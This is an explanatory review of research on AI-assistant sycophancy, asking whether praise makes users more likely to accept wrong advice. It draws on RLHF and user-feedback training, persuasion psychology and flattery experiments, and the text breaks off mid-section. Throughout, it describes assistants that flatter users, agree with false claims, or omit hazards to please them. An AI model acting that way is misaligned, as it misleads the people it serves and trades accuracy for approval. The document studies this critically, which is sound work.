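# Does flattery from an AI assistant make users more likely to accept wrong advice?

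## What the question means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often compliment the people who ask them questions. This flattery is part of a wider pattern that researchers call sycophancy, in which an assistant pleases its user at the expense of accuracy or candour. Research on sycophancy has grown quickly since 2023, but most of it is about assistants that agree with their users too readily. Fewer studies address the narrower question of whether praise makes people easier to mislead.

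Suppose someone asks an assistant how to keep cooked rice overnight. The assistant replies, "Leave it covered on the counter and reheat it until it steams. The heat makes it safe." This is wrong. Bacteria that survive cooking can grow in rice at room temperature and leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy, so the rice belongs in the fridge. Suppose instead that the assistant had begun with "What a smart question! Most people never think to ask," and then given the same advice. The question is whether that opening would make the person more likely to leave the rice out.

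### Flattery, agreement, warmth and sycophancy

The added opening is flattery: praise of the user, or of the user's question, work or judgement, whether or not the user deserves it. That last clause departs from ordinary usage. The dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mostly describe insincere praise of powerful people for the sake of some advantage, and Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, trace a similar idea through communication research, where flattery is overt, excessive and often strategic. But an assistant has no career to advance, and the user on the receiving end may have no idea whether the compliment was earned. (The rice question is, in fairness, a decent question.)

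Assistants' praise also seems to follow merit only loosely. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) scored how much praise each reply contained and estimated how much was warranted, given the quality of the user's contribution and the ability one would expect of that user. They sorted replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 into ten groups by warranted praise. From the lowest group to the highest, warranted praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12 on their scale, while actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The size of this mismatch is uncertain because the estimates of warranted praise rest on the judgement of two of the paper's authors, and two veteran schoolteachers agreed with them only moderately. Still, if users get fairly similar levels of praise whether or not they earned it, a definition of flattery that covered only undeserved praise would leave out much of the praise that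 might sway them.

Agreement means endorsing the user's stated view or action. Warmth is a friendly, caring tone, with or without praise. Sycophancy covers agreement, praise and avoiding criticism when an assistant uses them to please the user and is less accurate or candid as a result.

An assistant can praise a user, agree with them or be warm without doing the other two. If a user writes that reheating makes rice left out overnight safe, the reply "Saving leftovers is a good habit, but reheating won't make that rice safe" praises the user but disagrees. "Yes, it does" agrees without praise. "Oh no, I'm sorry to spoil your dinner! Please throw it out" is warm but neither praises nor agrees. A reply can also be sycophantic without any of the three. If the user asks for comments on a week's meal plan in which Tuesday's rice is left out overnight, the reply "You need onions for Thursday" may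 please them by not mentioning the hazard.

An assistant that agrees with a false claim may be sycophantic or simply mistaken. The agreement is sycophantic only if the same assistant would have given the right answer to someone who had expressed no view. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, therefore used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They studied agreement and praise in several language models by averaging each model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) over examples with and without each behaviour. They then added the difference between the two averages to the activations while the model was writing. Adding the difference for praise produced more praise and left agreement nearly unchanged, while adding the difference for agreement with false claims produced more agreement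 and left praise nearly unchanged. The main tests used simple sums and one-line facts, though the separation also held in unscripted conversations of several turns. Training a model to stop agreeing with users' false claims therefore does not necessarily reduce its praise.

These behaviours can still occur together. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) varied warmth and found that the warmer models also made more errors when users stated a belief. This is one reason to check what each study varied. Another is that studies of "sycophancy" measure different things. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual pushback. It ranked as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks for validation and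 indirectness in replies to people seeking personal advice.

### Two routes to error

A user can end up with a wrong answer through an endorsed error or an introduced error. In an endorsed error, the user already holds a mistaken belief and the assistant agrees with it, as when the user says that reheating the rice makes it safe and the assistant says yes. In an introduced error, the user has no view beforehand, and the assistant introduces the mistake along with praise that makes the user more likely to accept it.

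The question is chiefly about errors that the assistant introduces, but much of the research concerns users' own errors that the assistant endorses. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI sycophancy and sorted them by the behaviour they covered (a paper could count more than once). Forty-four dealt with models that openly give in to a user's factual or logical error, and twelve with explicit praise of the user's abilities, character, reasoning or work. Many of the 70 examine what models write, and there are still few experiments on what users then do.

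Part of the reason is that assistants tend to react. Du and colleagues argue that a skilled human flatterer creates openings for praise and may endorse a position before the other person has finished stating it, whereas an assistant typically agrees only once the user's stance, interpretation or emotion is explicit. This seems right for agreement, since there has to be something to agree with. It fits praise less well, because an assistant can say "What a smart question!" to a user who has only asked a question.

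When an assistant endorses a user's existing mistake, the user may keep believing it because of the endorsement or because they would have believed it anyway, and any compliment is another possible cause. Some experiments on agreement deliberately control for praise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave every version of the chatbot identical instructions on tone and varied only how it responded to participants' views. This is a sensible way to study agreement, but it doesn't measure the effect of praise.

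*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) is closer to an experiment on introduced errors. Its 199 participants answered six factual questions, each shown with a chatbot's suggested answer, and every participant saw three right suggestions and three wrong ones. Half the design is very close to the rice example, because the wrong answer came from the chatbot and the warm version always opened with "Amazing question!" But the warm version also added emojis, emotional language and a friendly sign-off, so the experiment compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one, and flattery was only part of the warmth.

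### Accepting advice and checking it

Acceptance means that the user's final answer or action follows the assistant's advice. Over-reliance is acceptance of advice that is wrong. Scrutiny is the effort a user puts into checking advice, in thought or by consulting other sources. (Yazan and colleagues use "agreement" for acceptance, meaning that the user agrees with the chatbot, which is the reverse of the sense above.)

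Acceptance and over-reliance are things people do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that over-reliance is an action, not a feeling or attitude, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) also distinguishes reliance from trust. A person can follow a system they distrust because they have nothing better, and someone else might say they trust its advice but not follow it. So a study showing that compliments raise users' ratings of an assistant does not show that anyone accepted a wrong answer.

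Some researchers use "over-reliance" more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) limits it to cases where the user's first answer was right, the AI's advice was wrong, and the user switched. This is a clean test because the advice demonstrably made the answer worse. But it excludes people who had no answer to begin with, like the person who asked about the rice, and they are the typical case for introduced errors.

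Scrutiny is harder to observe. Yazan and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that logged which pages they opened before answering. This is clearly better than asking people afterwards whether they had looked anything up, but it misses users who question an answer without opening a page. More scrutiny also does not always mean less acceptance, since people can check an answer and be misled by what they find, or reject it without checking. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work finding that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may scrutinise its reasoning less. Whether compliments have a similar effect is a separate question.

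Suppose an experiment finds that praise raises acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 50%. To interpret this result, we also need to know how praise affected acceptance of right advice. If 80 of 100 pieces of advice are right and 20 are wrong, the ten-point rise means that users follow two more wrong ones. If praise also raised acceptance of right advice from 70% to 80%, they follow eight more right ones as well. Praise has then made users more willing to follow the assistant in general, and they might well be better off, depending on how often they would have found the right answer on their own. If acceptance of right advice stayed at 70%, users follow two more wrong pieces of advice and no more right ones, so their discrimination (their ability to tell right advice from wrong) has got worse.

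Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make this separation formal. They define a person's reliance level as

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

where $a$ is the person's final decision, $y^{AI}$ is the AI's recommendation and $y^{H}$ is what the person would have said alone. It is the chance of going with the AI when the two differ. They compare a real decision-maker with an ideally rational one and split the shortfall in two: the part due to following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the part due to following it on the wrong occasions. Without the split, they point out, results can look contradictory. A person working with an AI may do worse than the AI would alone, which suggests they should have followed it more, while most of their losses come from accepting its mistakes, which suggests they should have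 followed it less.

With flattery, it matters both how readily users accept advice and how well they tell right advice from wrong. A compliment carries no information about whether the rice advice is correct, so it seems unlikely to help users judge the advice unless it prompts them to check more. It could easily change how readily they accept it. Signal detection theory offers standard measures for separating these two effects, all of which require the experimenter to include right advice as well as wrong.

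### Where the praise might come from

The question also concerns how assistants are trained. A company starts with a language model that has learned to continue text and tunes it on examples of good replies. It then usually applies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce replies that people, or a reward model standing in for them, score highly. To build the reward model, engineers ask people to pick the better of two replies to the same message, then use many such choices to train a second model to score any reply. In the standard version, which *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) sets out, the reward model predicts that people will prefer reply A to reply B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If A scores one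 point higher than B, the predicted probability is about 73%. The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Engineers use the reward model to save money and labour. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that it minimises the need for direct human input while keeping the scores tied to human preferences.

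User approval is any signal that a person liked a reply, such as a thumbs-up, a rating or a choice between two replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this signal traditionally comes from paid annotators, who compare replies according to written guidelines, but it can also come directly from the public. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply, which people do for roughly one message in a thousand. Meta combined this model with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI also added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

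A heart or a thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply, but not why. Someone who has never heard of the toxin in rice may like the flattering wrong reply at least as much as a plain correct one, and their rating will then count in favour of the wrong reply in the training data. If this happens often enough, the reward model will learn to score compliments highly, and the assistant will learn to give them.

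The claim that praise makes people more likely to accept errors is separate from the claim that training a model for approval produces such praise. Either could be true without the other. Compliments might mislead users but come mainly from the text a model first learned from, or from a company's deliberate choice of a friendly style. Or training for approval might produce many compliments that users learn to skim past. Testing the first claim requires an experiment in which users see the same advice with and without praise. The second can be tested without users, by comparing models or the scores that reward models give to replies with and without praise.

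Many specialists already believe something close to the claim about training. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 88.7% agreed that RLHF or similar preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy, while 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic replies. But those questions were about sycophancy as a whole. Much of the literature focuses on agreement with users, so it is hard to know how many of the experts were thinking of compliments.

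## Why praise might lower or raise scrutiny

Several theories of persuasion imply that a compliment could make people less careful with the advice that comes with it. Others imply that it could make them more careful, or that it has no effect once people have learned to expect it. Psychologists developed most of these theories before chatbots existed, to explain how people respond to speeches, advertisements and salespeople, so applying them to an AI assistant takes some guesswork. They are still useful because they differ on whether praise raises or lowers acceptance, whether it affects right and wrong advice alike, and whether it makes users check less.

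### Liking as a shortcut

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012) describes two ways people assess a message. They can work through its content (systematic processing) or apply a simple rule, such as "experts know best," to something easy to notice (heuristic processing). Rules take less effort but usually leave people less sure of their conclusion. A person's sufficiency threshold is how sure they want to be, and they think carefully only while their confidence is below it.

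Suppose the person with the cooked rice wants to be 80% sure before leaving it on the counter. Without a compliment, the assistant's advice leaves them 65% sure, so they think about whether heat really makes the rice safe, or they look it up. If a compliment makes the assistant more likable, and they tend to believe those they like, the same advice might leave them 80% sure, and they stop checking without having learned anything more about rice. This mechanism predicts less scrutiny and more acceptance of both right and wrong advice. The effect should be smaller when more is at stake. Someone cooking for a newborn's exhausted parents might want to be 99% sure, and liking the assistant won't make them that confident.

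Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested the idea by having students read an interview with a university administrator. He called undergraduates either responsible and mature or irresponsible and immature, then argued for an unpopular position, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. About half the students expected to discuss that topic at a later session. Among students who did not expect a discussion, the administrator who praised undergraduates shifted opinion by 2.59 points on a 15-point scale, and the one who insulted them shifted it by 1.18. Among students who expected a discussion, the shifts were 2.48 and 1.88, and the difference was not statistically significant.

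The model predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the effect of likability did not differ significantly between the two groups of students. Chaiken also compared praise with insults, so the insults alone could have caused the effect. The students did rate the administrator who praised undergraduates as more expert and more trustworthy, which supports the step from liking to credibility. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) provides clearer evidence for the step from credibility to acceptance. When the task mattered little to participants, the source's credibility alone determined their attitudes, whether the arguments were strong, weak or ambiguous.

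The elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, makes a similar prediction. The less able or willing people are to think carefully about an issue, which the model calls "elaboration", the more they rely on peripheral cues such as an attractive source. But Petty and Cacioppo also argue that the same feature of a message can work in several ways. Praise might serve as a cue, change how much people think, or bias their thinking towards reasons in favour. It could even serve as an argument. If an assistant writes, "You've got great instincts in the kitchen, so trust your nose," the compliment is the reason for following the advice. It is a bad reason, because rice can smell fine and still contain the toxin.

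This flexibility helped Petty and Cacioppo make sense of a literature in which almost every variable had increased persuasion in some studies, reduced it in others and made no difference in the rest. But because the theory can accommodate all three results, it is little help in predicting the effect of praise unless we can say beforehand which role the praise will play.

*Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) applies these ideas to AI assistants. Jaidka and Cai argue that users take politeness, coherence and responsiveness as signs of competence, and that users with little at stake rely on fluency and confidence instead of engaging critically with the content. Their article is conceptual and does not isolate praise. They cite a tracking study of 900 American adults, who clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits where they saw an AI-generated summary. If people check sources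 that rarely, praise can hardly reduce clicks further, but it could still make them think less carefully about the answer.

### Confidence and timing

Praise might also raise people's confidence without making the assistant seem any more credible. In *The Effect of Self-Affirmation in Nonthreatening Persuasion Domains*, Briñol, Petty and colleagues (2007) argued that people who gain confidence before they receive a message think about it less, because they feel less need for new information. If they gain confidence afterwards, they rely more on whatever they already thought about the message, an effect psychologists call self-validation.

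In the first two experiments, students in Madrid read an advertisement for a new mobile phone. Some saw strong arguments (the phone was waterproof, shock-resistant and used very little battery) and others saw weak ones (it had a clock and a two-digit password). Some students also wrote about experiences tied to their most important values, an exercise called self-affirmation, while the rest wrote about values that mattered little to them. People who think carefully about an advertisement should respond much better to strong arguments than to weak ones, so the gap between the two sets of ratings indicates how much the students' judgement depended on the arguments.

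When students did the writing before seeing the advertisement, affirmation narrowed the gap between their ratings of the phone after strong and weak arguments. On a nine-point scale, unaffirmed students rated it 7.4 after strong arguments and 4.3 after weak ones, while affirmed students rated it 6.6 and 4.8. When the writing came after the advertisement, affirmation widened the gap. Unaffirmed students gave ratings of 5.3 and 3.8, and affirmed students 5.6 and 3.1. A third experiment assigned the timing at random and used only strong arguments. Affirmation beforehand lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.7, and affirmation afterwards seemed to raise it from 5.1 to 5.7, though the evidence for that rise was weaker (p = 0.08). In a fourth experiment, affirmed students reported feeling more confident. Briñol and colleagues conclude that a shop assistant with a weak case should ask about a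 customer's values before presenting it, and one with a strong case should ask afterwards.

The students most relevant to over-reliance wrote first and then saw weak arguments. Affirmation raised their ratings from 4.3 to 4.8, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). Early affirmation had a clearer effect on students who saw strong arguments, leading them to give those arguments less credit. If praise works the same way, a compliment at the start of a reply could reduce acceptance of good advice at least as much as it increases acceptance of bad advice.

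Affirmation differs from praise, though, because students who write about their own values aren't being judged by anyone else. A compliment from an assistant might raise their confidence less than affirmation does, because it takes no effort to give, or more, because it seems to come from outside themselves. The experiments also measured opinions of a phone, which is quite different from acting on advice.

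Wrong advice can also come with a convincing argument. "The heat makes it safe" is false, but it sounds like a good reason to someone who has never heard of the toxin. That person would have mostly favourable thoughts about the advice, and a compliment afterwards would make them rely on those thoughts more. Someone who vaguely remembered a warning about rice would have doubts, and the same compliment could strengthen them. So praise after the advice should make users more likely to accept errors they find convincing and less likely to accept errors they already suspect.

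A compliment such as "What a smart question!" usually opens a reply, so it comes before the advice. But if the user writes back and the next reply opens with "Great thinking!", that compliment comes after the first piece of advice and before the second. It could make the user more confident in their judgment of the first piece and less attentive to the second.

When a message is unwelcome, reminding people of their own worth can make them less defensive. The four experiments in *When self-affirmations reduce defensiveness* (2010) suggest that this may work only if the reminder comes before people start to defend themselves. Suppose someone has left rice out overnight for years. "Saving leftovers is a good habit, but please put the rice in the fridge" might persuade them where a blunt correction would not. Praise could just as easily make someone more likely to accept a mistaken correction.

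### Good mood and returned favours

Compliments are pleasant, and a good mood might reduce scrutiny. On one account, people treat their feelings as information about their situation, so when they feel good, they assume nothing is wrong and see little need to think carefully. This account predicts that praised users will be less sensitive to the quality of the advice, much as in the first phone experiment. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, positive feelings can also act as a cue, in which case praise would make users more likely to accept both good and bad advice.

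Mood could also explain the effects of affirmation, so Briñol and colleagues measured it in their third experiment. The affirmation exercise changed people's opinions of the phone without measurably changing their mood, so mood is unlikely to explain their results. Self-affirmation usually left mood unchanged in earlier studies too. Mood could still affect praised users, though, because a compliment seems more likely to cheer people up than a writing exercise.

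People also tend to feel they should return favours. If a compliment counts as a favour, ignoring the advice that comes with it may seem ungracious, so people may follow the advice without believing it any more. This could explain why a flattered customer buys the jacket. The explanation is less convincing for the rice, because leaving rice on the counter does nothing for the assistant.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a related motive that may carry over better to chatbots. People who want an interaction to go smoothly sometimes follow the rule "go along to get along". A user doing this might type "Thanks, will do!" and then not follow the advice, so this motive would produce more agreement during the conversation than action after it. A study that counted polite replies as acceptance would overstate the effect.

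### Confidence in one's own answer

Extra confidence can also protect people from bad advice. If praise convinces users that their own judgement is good, they have less reason to replace it with the assistant's.

Suppose a user averages their own estimate with the assistant's, weighting each by how precise they think it is, where precision is one divided by the variance. If both seem equally precise, the assistant's estimate gets half the weight. If praise then makes the user think their own estimate is twice as precise, the assistant's share falls to a third. The user now moves less toward the assistant's answer whether it is right or wrong, without getting any better at telling right advice from wrong.

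Whether this protection outweighs any loss of scrutiny depends largely on whether the user already has an answer. The person who asked about the rice has no answer for extra confidence to protect. If a user already believes that reheating makes the rice safe and the assistant agrees, extra confidence only makes the mistake harder to correct. The protection works when the user has the right answer and the assistant contradicts it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* counts over-reliance only in this situation, so experiments that use its definition are more likely to find that praise protects people than experiments on users with no prior view.

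What the assistant praises probably also matters. "You clearly know your way around a kitchen" gives users some reason to trust their own view about rice. "What a smart question!" gives them less reason to, because it praises them for asking, which people do when they don't know the answer.

### Suspicion of a motive

Compliments can backfire when people think they know the motive behind them. In their 1994 persuasion knowledge model, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people learn over their lives how others try to persuade them, and that a remark's meaning changes once they recognise it as a tactic. "That colour really suits you" is pleasant to hear from a friend, but from a salesperson on commission it may make the customer wonder what the salesperson wants.

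A suspicious user might check the advice more carefully, which should help them tell right advice from wrong if they find reliable information. Or they might dismiss the advice without checking, which reduces acceptance of right and wrong advice alike. According to Petty and Cacioppo, a warning that someone intends to persuade can likewise change both how hard people think and the direction their thoughts take.

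People can doubt a flatterer's sincerity and still find the flatterer persuasive. In Chaiken's second experiment, an administrator praised students' university and city and then gave one argument for his position, or insulted both and gave five. Students rated the one who praised them as more likable but less sincere. Even so, students who had little at stake moved 4.68 points towards his position, compared with 2.18 points towards that of the administrator who insulted them. (Part of the doubt about his sincerity may have come from his giving only one argument.)

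The motive behind an assistant's praise is also harder to identify than the motive behind a salesperson's. Users may suspect that the company wants them to keep coming back, but that is no reason to mislead them about rice. Someone who thinks "it writes that to everyone" might therefore ignore the compliment and still follow the advice.

### Correcting for expected slant

Users who know that an assistant tells people what they want to hear can allow for it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) give a simple mathematical model of this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, but their model concerns advice that leans towards the user's existing view, which is closer to agreement than to praise.

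In the model, a user starts with an estimate $\mu$ of the best answer. The assistant has its own honest but imperfect estimate $s$ and knows which way the user leans, $d$, which is $+1$ for a user who leans high and $-1$ for one who leans low. It dislikes misstating its estimate but also likes to please, and the best compromise between the two is to report

$$m = s + \beta d$$

where $\beta$ is the amount of slant. The user does not know $\beta$ but expects it to be $\bar\beta$ on average. They subtract the expected slant and combine what is left with their own estimate, giving a final answer of

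$$a = (1-w)\mu + w(m - \bar\beta d), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_\beta^2}$$

The weight $w$ that users give the advice depends on how uncertain they are ($\sigma_u^2$), how noisy the assistant's estimate is ($\sigma_a^2$) and how unpredictable its slant is ($\sigma_\beta^2$). Confident users have a small $\sigma_u^2$, so they give advice less weight, as in the previous mechanism. An unpredictable slant also reduces the weight, so users benefit less from the assistant's good advice.

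Suppose Ana and Ben are each selling the same model of second-hand bicycle. Ana thinks hers is worth £300 and Ben thinks his is worth £200. Both bicycles are worth £240, which is also the assistant's honest estimate. The assistant shifts its estimate by £20 towards each seller's view, so it tells Ana £260 and Ben £220. If they expect a £20 shift, they both work out that the honest estimate is £240. Each then averages that figure with their own estimate, so Ana settles on £270 and Ben on £220. The gap between them has halved from £100 to £50, and both are closer to the true value despite the sycophancy.

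Now suppose they still expect a £20 shift, but the assistant shifts its estimates by £50, telling Ana £290 and Ben £190. Correcting for only £20, Ana takes the honest estimate to be £270 and settles on £285, while Ben takes it to be £210 and settles on £205. The extra slant makes each final estimate £15 less accurate. Even the ordinary £20 shift can make users less accurate if they expect no slant. Ana would take £260 at face value and settle on £280 instead of £270.

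In general, advice changes the gap between two such users by

$$w\left[2(\beta - \bar\beta) - \Delta\mu\right]$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the original gap. When the slant is what users expect, the first term is zero and advice brings them together. Only unexpected slant works against this, and it drives them further apart than they were without advice only if it exceeds half the original gap. For Ana and Ben, that would take more than £50 of slant that they had not allowed for. Conlon and Schwardmann offer the model to explain why sycophantic advice brought people's choices closer together in their own experiment, so that experiment is not an independent test of it.

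The same reasoning applies, at least loosely, to praise. If an assistant compliments everyone, users can learn little about themselves from its compliments, and experienced users should learn to ignore them. The praise that Vennemeyer and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4's replies deserves little weight because it rose only slightly with merit. An unusually specific compliment, or one from an assistant that rarely gives any, could still have an effect. Ordinary praise could also affect someone new to chatbots.

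Users can make this kind of correction only for influences they notice, and Chaiken and Ledgerwood point out that heuristics can affect people's judgements without their being aware of it. Someone might sincerely regard an assistant's compliments as empty and still trust it a little more because of them. Correcting for slant also doesn't protect users from honest mistakes. Even a perfect correction leaves them as vulnerable as they would have been without the praise. If the assistant's own estimate of the bicycle's value were £400, Ana and Ben could remove the slant perfectly and still be misled. A user who ignores "What a smart question!" may still follow the wrong advice and leave the rice on the counter.

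### What each mechanism predicts

The table compares advice given with praise to the same advice given without it. "Convincing" describes how the advice seems to the user, whether or not it is right.

| Mechanism | Acceptance of right advice | Acceptance of wrong advice | Checking | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking as a shortcut | Rises | Rises | Falls | No change |
| Confidence before the advice | Falls if the advice is convincing | Rises if the advice is unconvincing | Falls | Rises |
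| Confidence after the advice | Rises if convincing, falls if not | Rises if convincing, falls if not | Little change in thinking already done; later checks may fall | Rises |
| Less defensiveness | Rises if the advice is unwelcome | Rises if the advice is unwelcome | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Good mood | Rises if mood acts as a cue; may fall if users overlook good reasons | Rises | Falls | No clear prediction |
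| Returning a favour | Rises, perhaps only in the conversation | Rises, perhaps only in the conversation | No change | No change |
| Trust in one's own answer | Falls if it contradicts that answer | Falls if it contradicts that answer | May fall | Rises |
| Suspicion of a motive | Falls if users dismiss the advice | Falls | Rises, unless users dismiss the advice | No change |
| Discounting expected praise | No change | No change | No change | No change |

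## Experiments on flattery by people and by early computers

Psychologists studied flattery for decades before AI assistants existed, and their experiments show fairly consistently that people like those who praise them. There is much less evidence on whether people also follow a flatterer's advice. In the few experiments closest to this question, flattery from a computer either made people less willing to follow its suggestions or made no clear difference.

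### Flattery between people

Edward Jones, an American social psychologist, defined the basic terms of this research in the 1964 book *Ingratiation*. Jones used the word for illicit strategies that people use to make themselves attractive to a particular person. The strategies are illicit because the ingratiator seems to offer one kind of exchange, such as friendship, while seeking something else. Jones's list of tactics includes complimenting the other person, adopting their opinions, presenting oneself in a good light and doing favours. Flattery and agreement were therefore separate tactics from the start of this research, although later studies often treat them as one.

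Jones also thought that a compliment should work best when it concerns something the person doubts about themselves, and that agreement should be most welcome when someone wants to believe something but isn't sure it is true. If that is right, "What a smart question!" would work better on a nervous cook than on a chef, and the nervous cook is probably also worse at spotting bad cooking advice.

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined the results of earlier research. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated someone's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked that person. Both effects varied with the tactic, the setting, how transparent the ingratiation was, and whether the rater was its target or only an observer.

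A 2003 meta-analysis by Higgins and colleagues examined influence tactics at work, and many of its outcomes combined interview ratings, performance ratings and measures of career success. Ingratiation had a correlation of 0.33 with these outcomes in laboratory studies and 0.21 in field studies, so it accounted for about 11% and 4% of the variation, respectively. For structured job interviews, Levashina and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.13 between interviewers' ratings and tactics that focus on the interviewer, such as compliments and agreement. The correlation was 0.26 for tactics in which candidates promoted their own qualities.

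These results are ratings of people and don't measure whether anyone accepted advice. The field correlations also don't establish causation, because capable candidates may also be better at charming people.

People can come to like someone more without thinking them more competent. In an experiment by Godfrey and colleagues, pairs of Princeton students who had never met talked for 20 minutes on two occasions, a week apart. Before the second conversation, the researchers told some of them to make their partner like them. Their partners' ratings of their likability rose from 6.55 to 7.35 on a ten-point scale, while ratings of their competence barely changed (5.85 before and 5.80 after). The students could use any tactic they wanted, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of praise. But the result fits poorly with the idea of liking as a shortcut, because these students, unlike Chaiken's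 administrator, became more likable without seeming more expert.

### Flattery with an obvious motive

Flattery may fail when people see what the flatterer wants. In a workplace study by Treadway and colleagues, ingratiation helped employees only if their supervisor didn't detect the motive. The more ingratiation a supervisor reported from an employee, the lower the supervisor rated that employee's interpersonal conduct. This is a correlation, however, and supervisors may be quicker to see scheming in people they already dislike.

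Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), argued that seeing through flattery undoes only part of its effect. In a series of experiments, they used department store leaflets that complimented readers on their fashion sense and were plainly meant to sell to them. In one version (HKUST, 2010), some participants had five seconds to answer each question about the store and others had as long as they liked. Those with five seconds rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably. Chan and Sengupta proposed that flattery produces an automatic good impression (an implicit attitude), that people form a corrected one when they think about it (an explicit attitude), and that both persist.

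The effect of a time limit is fairly weak evidence that two attitudes exist side by side. It shows that the correction takes more than five seconds, which would also be true if people had one attitude and revised it. A second experiment is more persuasive. Participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Among those who chose straight away, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, close to an even split, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose. People seem to have discounted the compliment almost completely at first and then stopped discounting it after a few days.

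If advice works the same way, a user might roll their eyes at "What a smart question!" and distrust the reply that evening, then follow it a week later when cooling another pot of rice. Most experiments would end too early to detect this harm. But choosing between two coupons is mostly a matter of taste, and neither choice is a mistake, so a vague good feeling about a shop can easily decide it. It is much less clear whether a vague good feeling about an assistant would also lead someone to accept a factual claim they had doubted.

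Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that, in the same series of experiments, participants were less susceptible to the leaflet's flattery if they had first written about a good trait of their own, and more susceptible if they had written about something they would like to change in themselves. This fits Jones's idea that compliments work best on people in doubt. It also suggests that the effect comes from wanting to feel good about oneself, a need that the first exercise had already met. Bad news about the store, such as high prices or a narrow range of clothes, lowered participants' considered ratings but not their implicit ones. A later correction might therefore fail to remove the good impression that praise had created.

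The implicit ratings were also better than the considered ratings at predicting what people said they would buy. The samples were not large, and one study had 55 students, according to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* still advises managers to flatter even customers they barely know. One feature of the experiments carries over well to AI assistants, because the leaflet was impersonal and paid every reader the same compliment, much as an assistant praises almost every question.

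Not all marketing research agrees. Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues (2023), in *Sincere praise and flattery*, cite work in which flattery lowered trust in the speaker and made customers less willing to buy. Higher sales also don't necessarily mean that flattery increased trust. In experiments that HKUST (2016) describes, people who watched someone else receive a compliment formed a worse implicit attitude to the flatterer, even when the praise seemed sincere. Yet they were more willing to buy a stylish and expensive product from the salesperson, apparently because they envied the person complimented.

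### Tips, favours and requests

Compliments can change what people do as well as what they feel. Seiter tested this in two restaurants in northern Utah with 94 parties of two. Two waitresses complimented some customers, but not others, on their choice of dish. Those who were complimented left tips averaging 18.94% of the bill, compared with 16.41% for the rest. The waitresses knew which tables they had complimented, so they may also have been friendlier to them in other ways. A tip also rewards the flatterer, so customers can leave a bigger one without changing their minds about the food.

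The obvious explanation is that people feel they owe something in return. *The Mediating Roles of Liking and Obligation* tested that explanation for favours, with 73 women at a university. Doing someone a favour made her like the person more and also made her feel more obliged. Liking then predicted whether she complied with a request, and obligation did not. If compliments work as favours do, people give in to a flatterer because they like them, and the sense of debt matters less than folk wisdom suggests. That would make the returned-favour mechanism weak even between people. (Compliments may not work as favours do, of course. A favour costs the giver something.)

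### Gratitude, pride and advice

A compliment can make people feel grateful to whoever gave it, and a much-cited pair of experiments suggests that gratitude makes people more open to advice. In the first, Gino and Schweitzer (*Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, 2008) asked 109 students to guess the weights of three people from photographs. Each student then watched one of three film clips, which showed a man receiving an unexpected favour from his coworkers, a man being treated unfairly, or fish swimming around the Great Barrier Reef. After a short writing task, the students guessed the weights again, this time with another participant's supposed estimates in front of them.

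Gino and Schweitzer measured how far the students moved towards those estimates with a standard ratio called the weight of advice:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}|}$$

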